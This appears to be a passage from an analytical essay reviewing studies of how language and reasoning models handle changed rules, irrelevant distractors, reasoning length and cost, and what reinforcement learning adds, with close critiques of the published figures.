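Ciphers and puzzles account for about four-fifths of o1-preview's total advantage over GPT-4o. The ciphers require a model to follow a long procedure exactly, and many of the puzzles require it to try combinations. o1-preview gained almost nothing on fictional worlds, where the real-life answer is wrong, because GPT-4o was already right more than 90% of the time. When a long passage described the alternative world, even a standard model could usually answer from the passage instead of from everyday knowledge.

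This fits the finding by Huang and colleagues that thinking mainly improves the careful application of given rules. But the fictional worlds are a weak test of recall because they came from existing films, games, television and anime, which the models may have read about, and the questions were multiple choice. Models could also do well on new rules without reasoning training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a standard model, scored 67.2% on the logic questions, slightly above o1-preview.

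### A family puzzle with different numbers

Suppose Alice has four brothers and one sister. How many sisters does each brother have? The answer is two, because Alice is his sister too. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) tested models on this puzzle many times with different small numbers.

The puzzle requires a small revision, though it doesn't change a rule. To get from Alice's siblings to her brother's, the model has to add Alice to the sisters, remove him from the brothers and leave everyone else in place. GPT-4 nearly always solved the puzzle with the numbers above but nearly always failed when Alice had four sisters and one brother. The most common wrong answer in that case was four, the number of sisters Alice has.

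The difficulty objection is weak here, because every version of the puzzle requires adding one to a small number. Nezhurina and colleagues also asked easier questions about the same families, such as how many girls there are in total. That question has the same answer as the original puzzle and needs the same addition. Models that had completely failed the original answered it correctly almost every time, so neither the arithmetic nor the family vocabulary was the obstacle.

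A later version of the study added reasoning models. By then the original puzzle was public, and some models appeared to have trained on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved it almost perfectly with three of the four sets of numbers but did badly on a closely related puzzle about Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues got the same pattern when they trained a small Llama model on examples of the original. This is strong evidence of recall, since the training improved results on the original puzzle but not on the related one.

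They therefore tested the reasoning models on newer puzzles. One replaces the siblings with friends who all know each other, and another has two circles of colleagues with one woman in both.

| Model and puzzle | Success with the easier numbers | Success with the harder numbers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, friends | Nearly 100% | 20% |
| o3-mini, colleagues | Above 90% | Below 10% |
| o1-preview, colleagues | Above 80% | Below 60% |

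In all three rows, Alice has one female friend or colleague in the easier version and six in the harder one. A model can easily list everybody when she has one friend or colleague, but with six it may work with totals and leave someone out. This is only a guess, but it would explain why GPT-4 also did best when Alice had one sister.

o1-mini had a different weakness. On a harder puzzle about counting cousins on both sides of a family, it scored close to zero, no better than most standard models, while o1-preview was right nearly every time. The two models came from the same company and the same month, so "reasoning models" is too broad a category for a single verdict.

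Reasoning training helped on the whole. Several mid-sized models trained on written reasoning, mostly from DeepSeek-R1, averaged between 40% and 60% on the newer puzzles, about as well as R1 or better. Standard models stayed below 20%. One of the mid-sized models had trained on only about 1,000 examples, so it more likely learned a way of working through problems than a large stock of similar puzzles.

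### Mathematics with false rules

Reinforcement learning might also make a model more likely to stick to the usual rules, since it rewards answers that are correct under them. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two small Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite some test problems so that each stated a false rule and asked for the answer under it.

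| Model | Ordinary problems | Problems with a false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 74.8% | 41.2% |
| 3 billion parameters | 64.2% | 36.0% |

In one problem, addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division, and the model has to evaluate (3x − 2)/(x − 2) at x = 0. Under the new order, the numerator is 3 × (0 − 2) = −6 and the denominator is −2, so the answer is 3. The model multiplied first, as usual, and got 1. In another problem, the number of divisors of 12 is found by adding 3 and 2 instead of multiplying them. The model found both numbers correctly but multiplied them.

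Chen and colleagues call this "definitive evidence" of pattern matching, which goes too far. An answer counted as correct only if it used the false rule and nothing else, so the larger model followed the false rule on about two problems in five. More importantly, they don't report how the models did on the altered problems before reinforcement learning. The drop may have been just as large then, so the result can't show that the training caused it. Both models are also far smaller than the leading reasoning models.

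Flawed questions explain only a small part of the drop. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 93% of them unambiguous and 95% solvable. Even if flaws had ruined 12% of the problems, the larger model's score would have fallen by about nine points, but it fell by almost 34.

Changing one rule consistently is harder than it looks, even for the person who writes the problem. One question redefines average speed as time divided by distance and asks about a car that covers 120 km in two hours. The official answer, 1/60 km/h, uses the new formula but keeps the old units. The units should be hours per kilometre.

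All the models in these changed-rule tests had appeared by early 2025. o1-preview had already closed the gap on the easier tasks of McCoy and colleagues, but results this old can't show whether the other gaps remain in late 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro's good scores on renamed planning tasks don't show this either, because the model could still use every rule it had learned.

### Causal "what if" questions

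Researchers also use "counterfactual" for questions about what would have happened if an event had been different. These questions usually change a fact and keep the rules. Suppose a lawn sprinkler runs only when the weather is sunny and the soil is dry, and it ran today. Would it have run if the day had been cloudy?

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,200 yes-or-no questions of this type, with nonsense words for the events so that everyday knowledge would not help. GPT-4o scored 52.8%, close to guessing, and 75.8% when the prompt led it through the causal analysis in stages. The study tested only standard models.

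Causal questions can require inferring a hidden value from an observed result, which changed-rule tasks don't. Suppose a program adds a secret number to its input, and it printed 10 when the input was 3. To say what it would have printed for an input of 5, one must first work out that the secret number is 7. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Executable Counterfactuals* that earlier tests left out this step. They compared questions that hide such a value with matching questions that reveal it. On programming problems, the reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect when given the value and got less than half right when they had to infer it. Both could follow the consequences of a change very well, so a low score on causal questions is poor evidence that a model can't apply a changed rule.

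In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six newer models 220 much more open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. The questions have no single correct answer, so GPT-5.4 graded each explanation on whether its causal links held together and whether it covered what a good answer should. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1.

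In this test, the error closest to a changed-rule error is drifting from the premise, for instance by assuming that people still have smartphones. This is the same kind of mistake as carrying at ten in a base-9 sum. Among answers that scored below 60, GPT-5.5 drifted in 14.5% and the other five models in 30% to 39%. Gaps in the causal story were more common in these answers for every model, at 49% to 70%, but a gap may only mean that the model left out a step it could have supplied.

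## Problems with irrelevant information added

In the changed-rule tests, a model had to use information in the prompt that it would normally reject. Experimenters can also add information that the model should ignore. The right answer stays the same, so any fall in the score comes from the addition. This is a more direct test of relevance handling than renaming or changing a rule, because a model that handles relevance well should get the same score with the same effort.

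### School problems with one clause too many

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GSM-IC, an early test of this kind that adds one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school maths problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is now 24. The added sentence compares Jessica's age with that of Claire's father twenty years ago. When it wrote out its steps, Codex, an early OpenAI model, solved 95.0% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the versions with an added sentence.

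Codex scored 63.1% when the added sentences were on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% when they were unrelated, such as a remark about someone's shoe size. Telling it that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its overall score to 77.8%. When Shi and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each problem, at least one was right 99.7% of the time, and a majority vote scored 88.1%. So Codex could nearly always find the right solution but often didn't on its first attempt.

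*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM-NoOp, a test whose irrelevant additions were harder to dismiss. Some of these Apple researchers later ran the puzzle study. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

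| Model | Without the extra clause | With the extra clause | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | −31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | −28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | −15.3 |

o1-preview lost about half as much as GPT-4o, while o1-mini did hardly any better than GPT-4o. The extra length wasn't the problem. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added two clauses that did affect the answer, o1-preview still scored 94.0%. An irrelevant clause did more harm than two relevant ones, even though the relevant ones required more work.

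Recall explains this well. School problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so a model trained on them may learn to use every number it is given. For example, Mirzadeh and colleagues noticed that models tended to turn any mention of a discount into a multiplication.

But some of the questions are also worded in a way that encourages the mistake. One is about how much Liam should pay now for school supplies, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". o1-preview took 10% off the bill and answered $261.90 instead of the correct $291. A person might also wonder why the question includes an assumption that makes no difference, since people usually mention things for a reason in ordinary conversation. Neither study tested people on its own problems, though Shi and colleagues cite psychological research in which irrelevant information lowered the accuracy of some children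 and even adults.

In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) looked for the source of the error inside Llama 3.3 70B, a standard model. Mirzadeh and colleagues never released GSM-NoOp, so Qu and Gomes wrote their own version. They also wrote a control in which the extra clause was a neutral description with the same length and numbers. The neutral clauses were less distracting, so an unused number isn't enough to explain the failures.

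They traced the failures to the stage where the model selects which operations to carry out, before it fills in the numbers. A small set of attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the text, did much of the selecting. Some of these heads made the wrong plan more likely, and others made it less likely. Strengthening the second group corrected about half of the failures, so the model evidently had some of the information it needed to reject the clause. Disabling either group ruined its performance on ordinary problems. The distractor therefore seems to have disrupted the components Llama uses to plan every solution, rather than a separate filter for irrelevant material.

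Reasoning models now do well on GSM-IC. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on the benchmark's hardest distractors. All three kept high accuracy however long the researchers made them reason. GSM-NoOp has no comparable update because the original problems are unavailable and Qu and Gomes tested only standard models.

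*BanglaMATH* (2025) found that adding just two related details to school math problems in Bangla still lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 by about 20%. *DAGGER* (2026) uses distractors about the people, objects and events already in a problem, arguing that a model can filter out a randomly chosen sentence by its surface features alone.

### An apple and an orange

Gema and colleagues then used an almost trivial problem. A typical prompt says that you have an apple and an orange and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Between the statement and the question, they inserted one to five distractors. In one version these were mathematical, such as the probability that the fruits are of particular varieties or weights. In another they were snippets of Python code that suggested a different way to count. Each version had 2,500 questions, 500 for each number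 of distractors.

The researchers tested the effect of reasoning length in two ways. First, they controlled the length by giving Claude and the open models a token budget and telling them to use all of it, and by setting OpenAI's models to low, medium or high effort. Second, they let the length vary naturally by having each model answer every question five times without a budget, then ranked the five answers from shortest to longest and compared accuracy across the ranks.

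With the mathematical distractors, all the models had nearly perfect accuracy when they did little or no reasoning. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer, whether the length was forced or natural. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest natural answers to 30% on its longest. o3's accuracy was much steadier, perhaps partly because it wrote less.

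The models ranked differently on the Python snippets, so none was simply good or bad at ignoring irrelevant information. When forced to reason for longer, Opus 4 fell to about 80% and R1 barely changed. o3 started lower than Opus 4 but improved with forced reasoning.

In their reasoning texts, the models often started on the distractors, considered the simple answer, then went back to the distractors and got the question wrong. They seemed to try to use all the information in the prompt. They also wrote more when the prompt had more distractors, although the question was no harder. A model that handled relevance well would not have needed the extra tokens. Like the third robot in Dennett's story, these models spent effort on things they should have ignored.

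Gema and colleagues also added unrelated passages about philosophy, cognitive biases and the behaviour of language models to the same counting questions. Accuracy stayed near perfect at every length, and the largest drop was about two points. The models could evidently ignore text on an unrelated subject, but they had trouble with text that looked like part of a maths or programming problem.

Another task in the paper comes closer to the relevance problem because the prompt doesn't clearly divide into a question and distractors. The model had to predict a student's grade from facts such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress level. In the real data, study time had by far the strongest link to grades, with a correlation of 0.73. Without reasoning, Opus 4 relied mostly on study time. When made to reason longer, it relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and its predictions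 became less accurate. Adding eight or sixteen examples of other students and their grades to the prompt corrected this.

Sleep and stress are reasonable to consider, and nothing in the prompt showed how much they mattered for these students. Opus 4's first guess happened to be better than the one it reached after more reasoning. This fits Sperber and Wilson's view that a sensible mind stops when further thought is no longer worth the effort, but a model can't always detect that point.

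### Puzzles that look famous

Gema and colleagues suspected that the models sometimes misjudged a question because it resembled a well-known problem. They wrote 812 simple questions in the style of famous paradoxes. In one, there is a room of n people and a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and the model has to say how many rooms there are (one). Google DeepMind had used a question like this on a recruitment page to catch applicants who relied on language models.

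Models often began by comparing the problem to the Birthday Paradox or the Sleeping Beauty problem, and then applied the complicated reasoning that the real puzzle requires. Opus 4 and R1 became less accurate as they reasoned longer.

The most telling result was that, with forced reasoning, accuracy tended to rise as distractors were added to these questions, most clearly for o3. If a model already picks out what matters, distractors should never help it and should only lengthen its search. But if o3 was recognising a famous puzzle and recalling the usual treatment, anything that hid the resemblance would help. The result is good evidence for recall, and it came from o3, the model that had best resisted the mathematical distractors in the ordinary counting task.

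These results don't show that o3 handles most problems this way, because the researchers designed the questions to trigger the wrong memory, and the version without distractors had only 92 questions. A person who knows the Birthday Paradox might also hesitate before answering "one". The models' mistake resembles GPT-4's in the puzzle about Alice's sisters, where GPT-4 gave a familiar-looking answer because the problem looked familiar.

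### Irrelevant text and misleading text

The counting questions are artificial, as Gema and colleagues acknowledge. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) instead added distractors to 11 existing datasets. The resulting benchmark, NoisyBench, has 2,766 questions, each in four versions. One version has no distractor. The other three begin with random documents, an old chat between other people and a chatbot, or misleading text chosen or written to resemble the question's subject. For most tasks, the added text is typically more than 12,000 tokens long.

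Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the misleading text. Its instructions were to make each problem harder without changing the answer, for instance by including typical pitfalls or reasoning that nearly works. For three datasets about finding answers in documents, the researchers used misleading passages that came with the data. These are Gemini 2.5 Pro's own results on six of the 11 datasets, with the average for all 11:

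| Dataset | Clean | Random documents | Unrelated chat | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| BBEH-Mini (hard reasoning problems) | 70.2 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 35.2 |
| MultihopRAG (combining facts from several documents) | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
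| TauBench Retail (customer service with tools) | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| Average of all 11 | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |

The averages match the individual scores, but they are harmonic means, which give extra weight to low scores. Gemini's ordinary averages are 80.2 for the clean version, 74.2 with random documents and 57.0 with misleading text. Misleading text therefore lowered Gemini's ordinary average by about 29%, compared with the 38% drop that Lee and colleagues report. The difference between the two kinds of average is larger for weak models. Their headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from a small model with 8 billion parameters, whose score on one tool task fell from 10.2 to 0.8. That model's ordinary average fell by about 45%.

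Even on the ordinary averages, misleading text lowered Gemini's scores nearly four times as much as random documents did. Lee and colleagues blur this difference when they write that random content made models misaligned and cite Gemini's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on BBQ. Gemini scored 60.5 with the misleading text, but still scored 90.0 with random documents.

The two kinds of text also test different abilities. A model can handle a random document just by identifying it as unrelated to the question, but with a plausible passage full of near-misses, it must also assess which claims to trust. It can fail at this even if it has correctly identified what the problem is about, so scores with misleading text depend on both judging relevance and judging reliability.

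Adding old chats lowered Gemini's score on the customer service tasks by almost half, while adding random documents lowered it very little. Old chats are a less obvious case, however, because the earlier part of a conversation usually matters in normal use. A customer may still want what they asked for ten minutes ago, so it is usually sensible for a model to take the earlier chat into account, although the situation in these tasks was unusual.

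Plainly irrelevant material was also a real problem for two models that did worse than Gemini with random documents. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 72.4 to 59.4 with unrelated chats, 54.1 with random documents and 47.6 with misleading text. gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 72.0 to 61.1 with random documents and 50.2 with misleading text.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether the amount of added text or its content lowered scores. When they combined several kinds of distractor and kept the total length the same, scores fell further than with any single kind. The models wrote more and made more mistakes when the added text resembled the question, but they didn't write more when it was longer. They seemed to pass over most of the text with little reasoning and to concentrate on whatever looked relevant, unlike Dennett's third robot, which went through everything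 and rejected it item by item. This counts as partial relevance handling, though their test of relevance was rather crude.

Models given a document search and a calculator scored higher on the clean questions than they did without these tools, but lower once distractors were added. Lee and colleagues think the models relied too heavily on what the tools returned, and that mistakes at one step carried over into the next.

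All the reasoning models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so it is uncertain how the leading models of late 2026 would do. They may do considerably better, since Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on the disguised planning tasks. But those tasks contained no misleading text, so progress on them doesn't guarantee progress on tests that do.

### Does longer reasoning cause the mistakes?

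Long answers were often wrong in both studies. The length might have caused the errors by giving the model more time to abandon the right answer, or confusion might have caused both the length and the errors. Suppose a model sometimes answers right away that an apple and an orange make two fruits, and sometimes gets confused by the probabilities and writes another thousand tokens. Its longest answers would be the least accurate even if the extra tokens did no harm.

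The natural-length results can't rule this out. Ranking five answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but not differences between attempts. Forced reasoning is the better test of cause because the researchers choose the length. Here is how the nine models did on the counting questions with mathematical distractors:

| Models | When forced to reason for longer | In their longer natural answers |
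|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | Accuracy fell | Accuracy fell |
| o4-mini, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B | Accuracy rose | Accuracy fell |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No clear trend | Accuracy fell |
| o3-mini and o3 | Little change | Little change |

Longer reasoning was probably part of the reason the Claude models' accuracy fell. An instruction to use every token might have suggested that the question was harder than it looked, but their accuracy also fell when the prompt said they didn't need to use the whole budget. For four other models, including R1, accuracy fell only when the prompt didn't control reasoning length. R1's fall from 70% to 30% is the most striking result in the study, but it is therefore weak evidence that longer reasoning made R1 worse. Gema and colleagues also ran a compressed version of R1, which may have behaved differently from the original.

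They found a similar split with logic puzzles that involve matching people to properties from a list of clues. When the models set the length of their own answers, all nine did worse in the longer ones. When the researchers forced the length, four models improved and the other five showed no clear trend, according to the researchers' summary. In the shortest unforced answers, the models worked through the clues systematically, while in the longest they often tested one guess after another and doubted earlier conclusions. These long answers look like inefficient searches by models whose reasoning had already gone wrong.

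NoisyBench has the same limitation. Lee and colleagues ranked five natural answers to each question and found that, when the prompt included misleading text, longer answers were less accurate on every dataset they checked. Without that text, longer answers were more accurate on two of those datasets. The distractors clearly changed how length related to accuracy, but they may have made the model both write more and fail more often, so the extra length may not have caused the errors.

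They also found that when Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, got a counting question wrong, its attention mechanism had weighted the distractors much more heavily. This extra weight could have caused the errors, or it could be a symptom of whatever did. Qu and Gomes provide stronger evidence of cause, since they altered the attention heads and saw the answers change, but they did this only in models without reasoning training.

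A better experiment would vary the number of distractors while keeping the necessary steps fixed, and measure both accuracy and tokens used. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) describes a way to build problems for such an experiment. The method starts with a network of linked quantities, marks the path that leads to the answer, and uses the quantities outside that path as distractors. This lets researchers set the number of steps and the number of distractors separately.

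Results are hard to interpret when they mix the effects of distractors and length. On *CogniLoad* (2025), a set of logic puzzles with adjustable length and share of distractors, GPT-5 mini solved 96% of the shortest puzzles and 44% of the longest. Those scores don't show how much of the drop came from distractors rather than length. In *GSM-Infinite* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 scored nearly four times as high as the previous best models on maths problems without irrelevant information, or noise. Adding noise lowered models' scores by varying amounts, and longer noise lowered them more. A large advantage on problems without noise may therefore not carry over to problems with it.

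### Rewarding a model for finding what matters

If telling relevant information from irrelevant is a skill, it should be possible to train models to do it. Lee and colleagues tried this with three fairly small models. They built training questions that came with distractors, hints, both or neither. The hints gave helpful background but didn't contain the answer.

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a model only when its final answer is right. A model can earn that reward by ignoring the text and relying on what it already knows, or by luck. Lee and colleagues added a second reward, for copying or paraphrasing the useful information into a marked part of the reasoning. Another model compared this passage with the correct reference and gave the reward if they matched. These are the average scores on NoisyBench with misleading text:

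| Model | Before training | Rewarded for right answers | Also rewarded for finding the useful information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The second reward added about two points for each model. For the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from rewarding right answers on questions with distractors, without guidance about which parts mattered. The second reward also reduced the share of reasoning texts that followed a distractor. The trained models improved on questions without distractors too. Training the models to imitate good answers, by contrast, usually made them worse.

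Some of the published gains are overstated. Lee and colleagues report that, with random documents, both rewards together raised Qwen3-4B's average from 35.7 to 55.5, an improvement of 55%. But the 11 individual scores average 44.6, not 55.5, which makes the improvement 25%. The Llama model's score appears to quadruple in the table, again mostly because it is a harmonic mean. Its ordinary average rose from 27 to 42, which is still a large gain.

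The starting scores of the two Qwen models are also puzzling. In the main results, Qwen3-4B scored 32.7 with misleading text and no extra training, almost as much as the 33.4 it reached after training in this experiment. On the AIME problems alone, its untrained score was 59.3 in the main results and 14.4 in the training results. Lee and colleagues say they used the same models throughout, but the gap suggests that the versions or settings differed. The training clearly helped the models as run in this experiment, but it is less clear whether it would add much to a Qwen model that was already reasoning at full strength.

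With those reservations, the results are some evidence that reward can improve a model's ability to pick out useful information from a text. They are weaker evidence about the relevance problem as Fodor described it, because another model had to decide which information was useful before the reward could work. The same procedure also produced the misleading texts for both training and testing, so the models may partly have learned to recognise that style of distractor. A fairer test would use kinds of distractors that were not in the training data.

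## What the gains cost and what the reasoning text reveals

In the distractor tests, many models used extra tokens on material they should have ignored. Measuring time and tokens can also test the search explanation on planning tasks, because a model that finds a plan by trying many candidates uses more of both with each one it tries.

### Time, price and tokens

When Valmeekam and colleagues tested the o1 models on 600 small Blocksworld tasks, they also recorded how long each model took.

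| Names used | o1-preview, seconds per task | o1-preview, seconds per solved task | o1-mini, seconds per task | Fast Downward, seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40 | 41 | 11 | 0.12 |
| Misleading words | 83 | 158 | 36 | 0.12 |
| Random strings | 111 | 298 | 55 | 0.12 |

Time per solved task is the total time divided by the number of successes, so o1-preview's lower scores on the disguised tasks also raise it.

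A plain search would take equally long whatever the names, as it did for the conventional planner Fast Downward, so o1-preview must have spent the extra time on something else. Perhaps it was working out what the words stood for, or considering moves that it would have dismissed at once under their usual names. In the second case, the familiar names had been helping it ignore those moves.

Time is a rough measure because it depends on the hardware and its load. The number of reasoning tokens is a better measure, but random strings inflate it. "Clear" is probably a single token, while its replacement, "tv30k33pzoulq16w", is several, so a model could take the same steps and still write far more tokens. Misleading words such as "province" avoid most of this problem, and o1-preview still took twice as long with them.

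Corrêa and colleagues counted Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning tokens and found that it sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens on the disguised tasks. Some of the extra tokens must come from the length of the strings, and the rest suggest that the model did more reasoning to make up for the missing names.

The o1 models were also expensive. At 2024 prices, o1-preview cost about 42 cents per task, o1-mini about 4 cents and GPT-4o less than one cent. Running Fast Downward on a personal computer cost almost nothing. OpenAI charged for the hidden reasoning tokens, and users could not limit how many the model generated.

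Adding an outside checker, which reported errors and prompted the model for a new plan, lowered the cost per solved task on long Blocksworld tasks but raised it on Sokoban. On the 110 long Blocksworld tasks, single attempts cost $52.12 and solved 26, or about $2.00 per solved task. Repeated attempts with the checker cost $139.36 and solved 108, or $1.29 per solved task. On Sokoban, the cost per solved task rose from about $6.10 to $8.50.

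A cheap standard model could also use this method. On a test about scheduling meetings, o1-mini solved 94% of the problems for $2.70, while GPT-4o-mini, with a checker and up to 50 rounds of guessing and checking, solved 97% for $2.48. Guessing and checking was enough to match o1-mini's score on that test, though this doesn't show that o1-mini was searching.

### How far exhaustive search can go

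Counting the possible arrangements of blocks shows where trying everything stops being practical. Suppose the hand is empty. To build k stacks out of n blocks, put the blocks in a row, which has n! possible orders, and cut the row at k − 1 of its n − 1 gaps. The order of the stacks on the table doesn't matter, so divide by k!. Adding up the results for every possible number of stacks gives the total:

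Arrangements of n blocks = Σ (n!/k!) × C(n − 1, k − 1), for k from 1 to n

Here C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the cuts. For five blocks, the sum is 120 + 240 + 120 + 20 + 1 = 501. (The earlier figure of 866 included arrangements with a block in the hand.)

| Blocks | Arrangements | Time to check them all at a million per second | Tokens to list them all at 20 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
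| 5 | 501 | 0.0005 seconds | about 10,000 |
| 6 | 4,051 | 0.004 seconds | about 81,000 |
| 10 | 58,941,091 | about a minute | about 1.2 billion |
| 20 | about 3.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> | about 10 million years | about 6.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

The figure of 20 tokens per arrangement is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. PlanBench's original tasks have at most five blocks, so a model could in principle solve them by listing every arrangement. With six blocks, the list would already exceed Gemini's limit. Real search programs skip most arrangements, but a program that checked only one in a million would still have to check more than 300 trillion arrangements of 20 blocks.

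Solving large tasks therefore requires a shortcut. Corrêa and colleagues often found a well-known one in Gemini's reasoning text, which is to move every block onto the table first. This strategy takes at most 4(n − 1) moves for n blocks, or 76 moves for 20 blocks. The largest task in their set had 477 blocks and would need at most 1,904 moves. At about ten tokens per move, that plan would fit within the token limit.

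It is harder to say whether the shortcut counts as relevance handling. It makes the starting arrangement irrelevant, because a block's earlier position doesn't matter once the block is on the table. But Blocksworld is one of the puzzles that Gemini identified even when they were disguised, so it may have reproduced a known method. In that case, whoever invented the method decided what to ignore.

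The method also ignores things that matter. Suppose ten blocks stand in one tower and the goal is to swap the top two. Leaving the lower eight in place takes eight moves, while taking the whole tower apart and rebuilding it takes 36. Gemini tended not to use parts of the starting arrangement that were already correct, which looks more like a learned routine than attention to the particular case. This was still reasonable, because any working plan counted as a success and the extra moves took little thought. A limit on the number of moves would show whether Gemini could notice the correct blocks when it needed to.

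The price of a given result can also fall over time. If it fell 13-fold a year, a 42-cent task would cost about a quarter of a cent after two years. This matters a lot to customers, but little to the frame problem, which concerns how effort grows as there is more to consider. If a model relied on exhaustive search, making each step a thousand times cheaper would only let it handle twelve blocks instead of ten. A falling price would be relevant if it resulted from models needing fewer steps, but cheaper chips and smaller models also lower it.

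### Does training add ability or improve the odds?

The choice between the explanations also depends on what reinforcement learning changes in a model. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models before and after this training. They had each model try every problem many times and measured pass@k, the share of problems with at least one right answer in k tries.

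The trained models did better with one try, but with tens or hundreds of tries, the original models overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 tries. On another, an original model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could.

A made-up example with two problems shows how both results can be true.

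| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one try | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one try | 1% | 0% |
| Average with one try | 3% | 30% |
| Average with 256 tries | 96% | 50% |

The original model solves problem B on only 1% of tries, but its chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries is 1 − 0.99<sup>256</sup>, or about 92%. Training made the model ten times as likely to succeed on a single try, but it also removed the model's only way of solving B. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made good answers more likely without adding new kinds of reasoning. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did widen the range of problems it could solve.

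Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give a simple reason why training has trouble going further. A common method scores a group of answers to the same problem and compares each score with the group's average:

Training signal for an answer = (its score − the group's average score) / the standard deviation of the group's scores

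If one answer in eight is right, that answer gets a signal of about +2.6 and each wrong one gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the signal is zero, so the model can't learn from problems that are too hard for it to solve.

Cai and colleagues got around this limit by having a teacher model write solutions to 20 hard problems in each of three rounds, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, success within 256 tries rose 9.8 points above the original models, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by half a point. The limit can evidently move, but the teacher's solutions account for part of the gain.

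Another reply is that in 256 tries, a model can reach the right number by luck, despite bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an answer only if the reasoning was also right. On that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its original at every number of tries up to 1,024. A small language model did most of the judging, however, and it can make mistakes. Yue and colleagues had checked some reasoning by hand, on problems that the models rarely solved. They checked 25 such school problems for each model and found at least one sound solution to 24 for the original model and 23 for the trained one. Luck can't explain much of that result, though the sample was small and the problems were fairly easy.

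The timing of the training may matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) started reinforcement learning earlier, before the model had seen worked solutions to the same questions, and success improved with both one try and 32. But Yue and colleagues sometimes found that the original model overtook the trained one only after hundreds of tries, so 32 may be too few to settle the disagreement. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), training enabled a small model to solve 29 school problems it had previously got wrong, but the untrained version solved all 29 within 64 tries. The paper also reports that longer training modestly improved reasoning.

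Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, studied what a model learns when its odds of success improve. They invented symbols for the numbers 0 to 10 and set two kinds of problem. In one, the model applied a series of operations to a known number, which suits working forwards. In the other, it was given the result and had to find the starting number, which suits working backwards. Before reinforcement learning, they taught some copies of a small model only one method and other copies both.

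The copies that could use only one method levelled off at about 50% to 60% on harder problems. Those that could use both reached at least 95%, mainly because they learned which method suited which problem. Choosing a method based on a problem's features is a modest way to handle relevance, but the model had only two methods to choose from, and the researchers saw no new ones.

The improvement from training may come from relatively few choices within an answer. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had an untrained model answer 120 competition problems. Whenever its most likely next token differed from the trained version's, they used the trained version's instead. This changed about 4% of the tokens and raised the score from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Just making the untrained model begin with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%. Adding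 words like "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit of the later replacements, so the particular choices mattered. Still, 4% of an average answer is about 250 tokens, more than the phrase "few decisions" in the paper's subtitle suggests.

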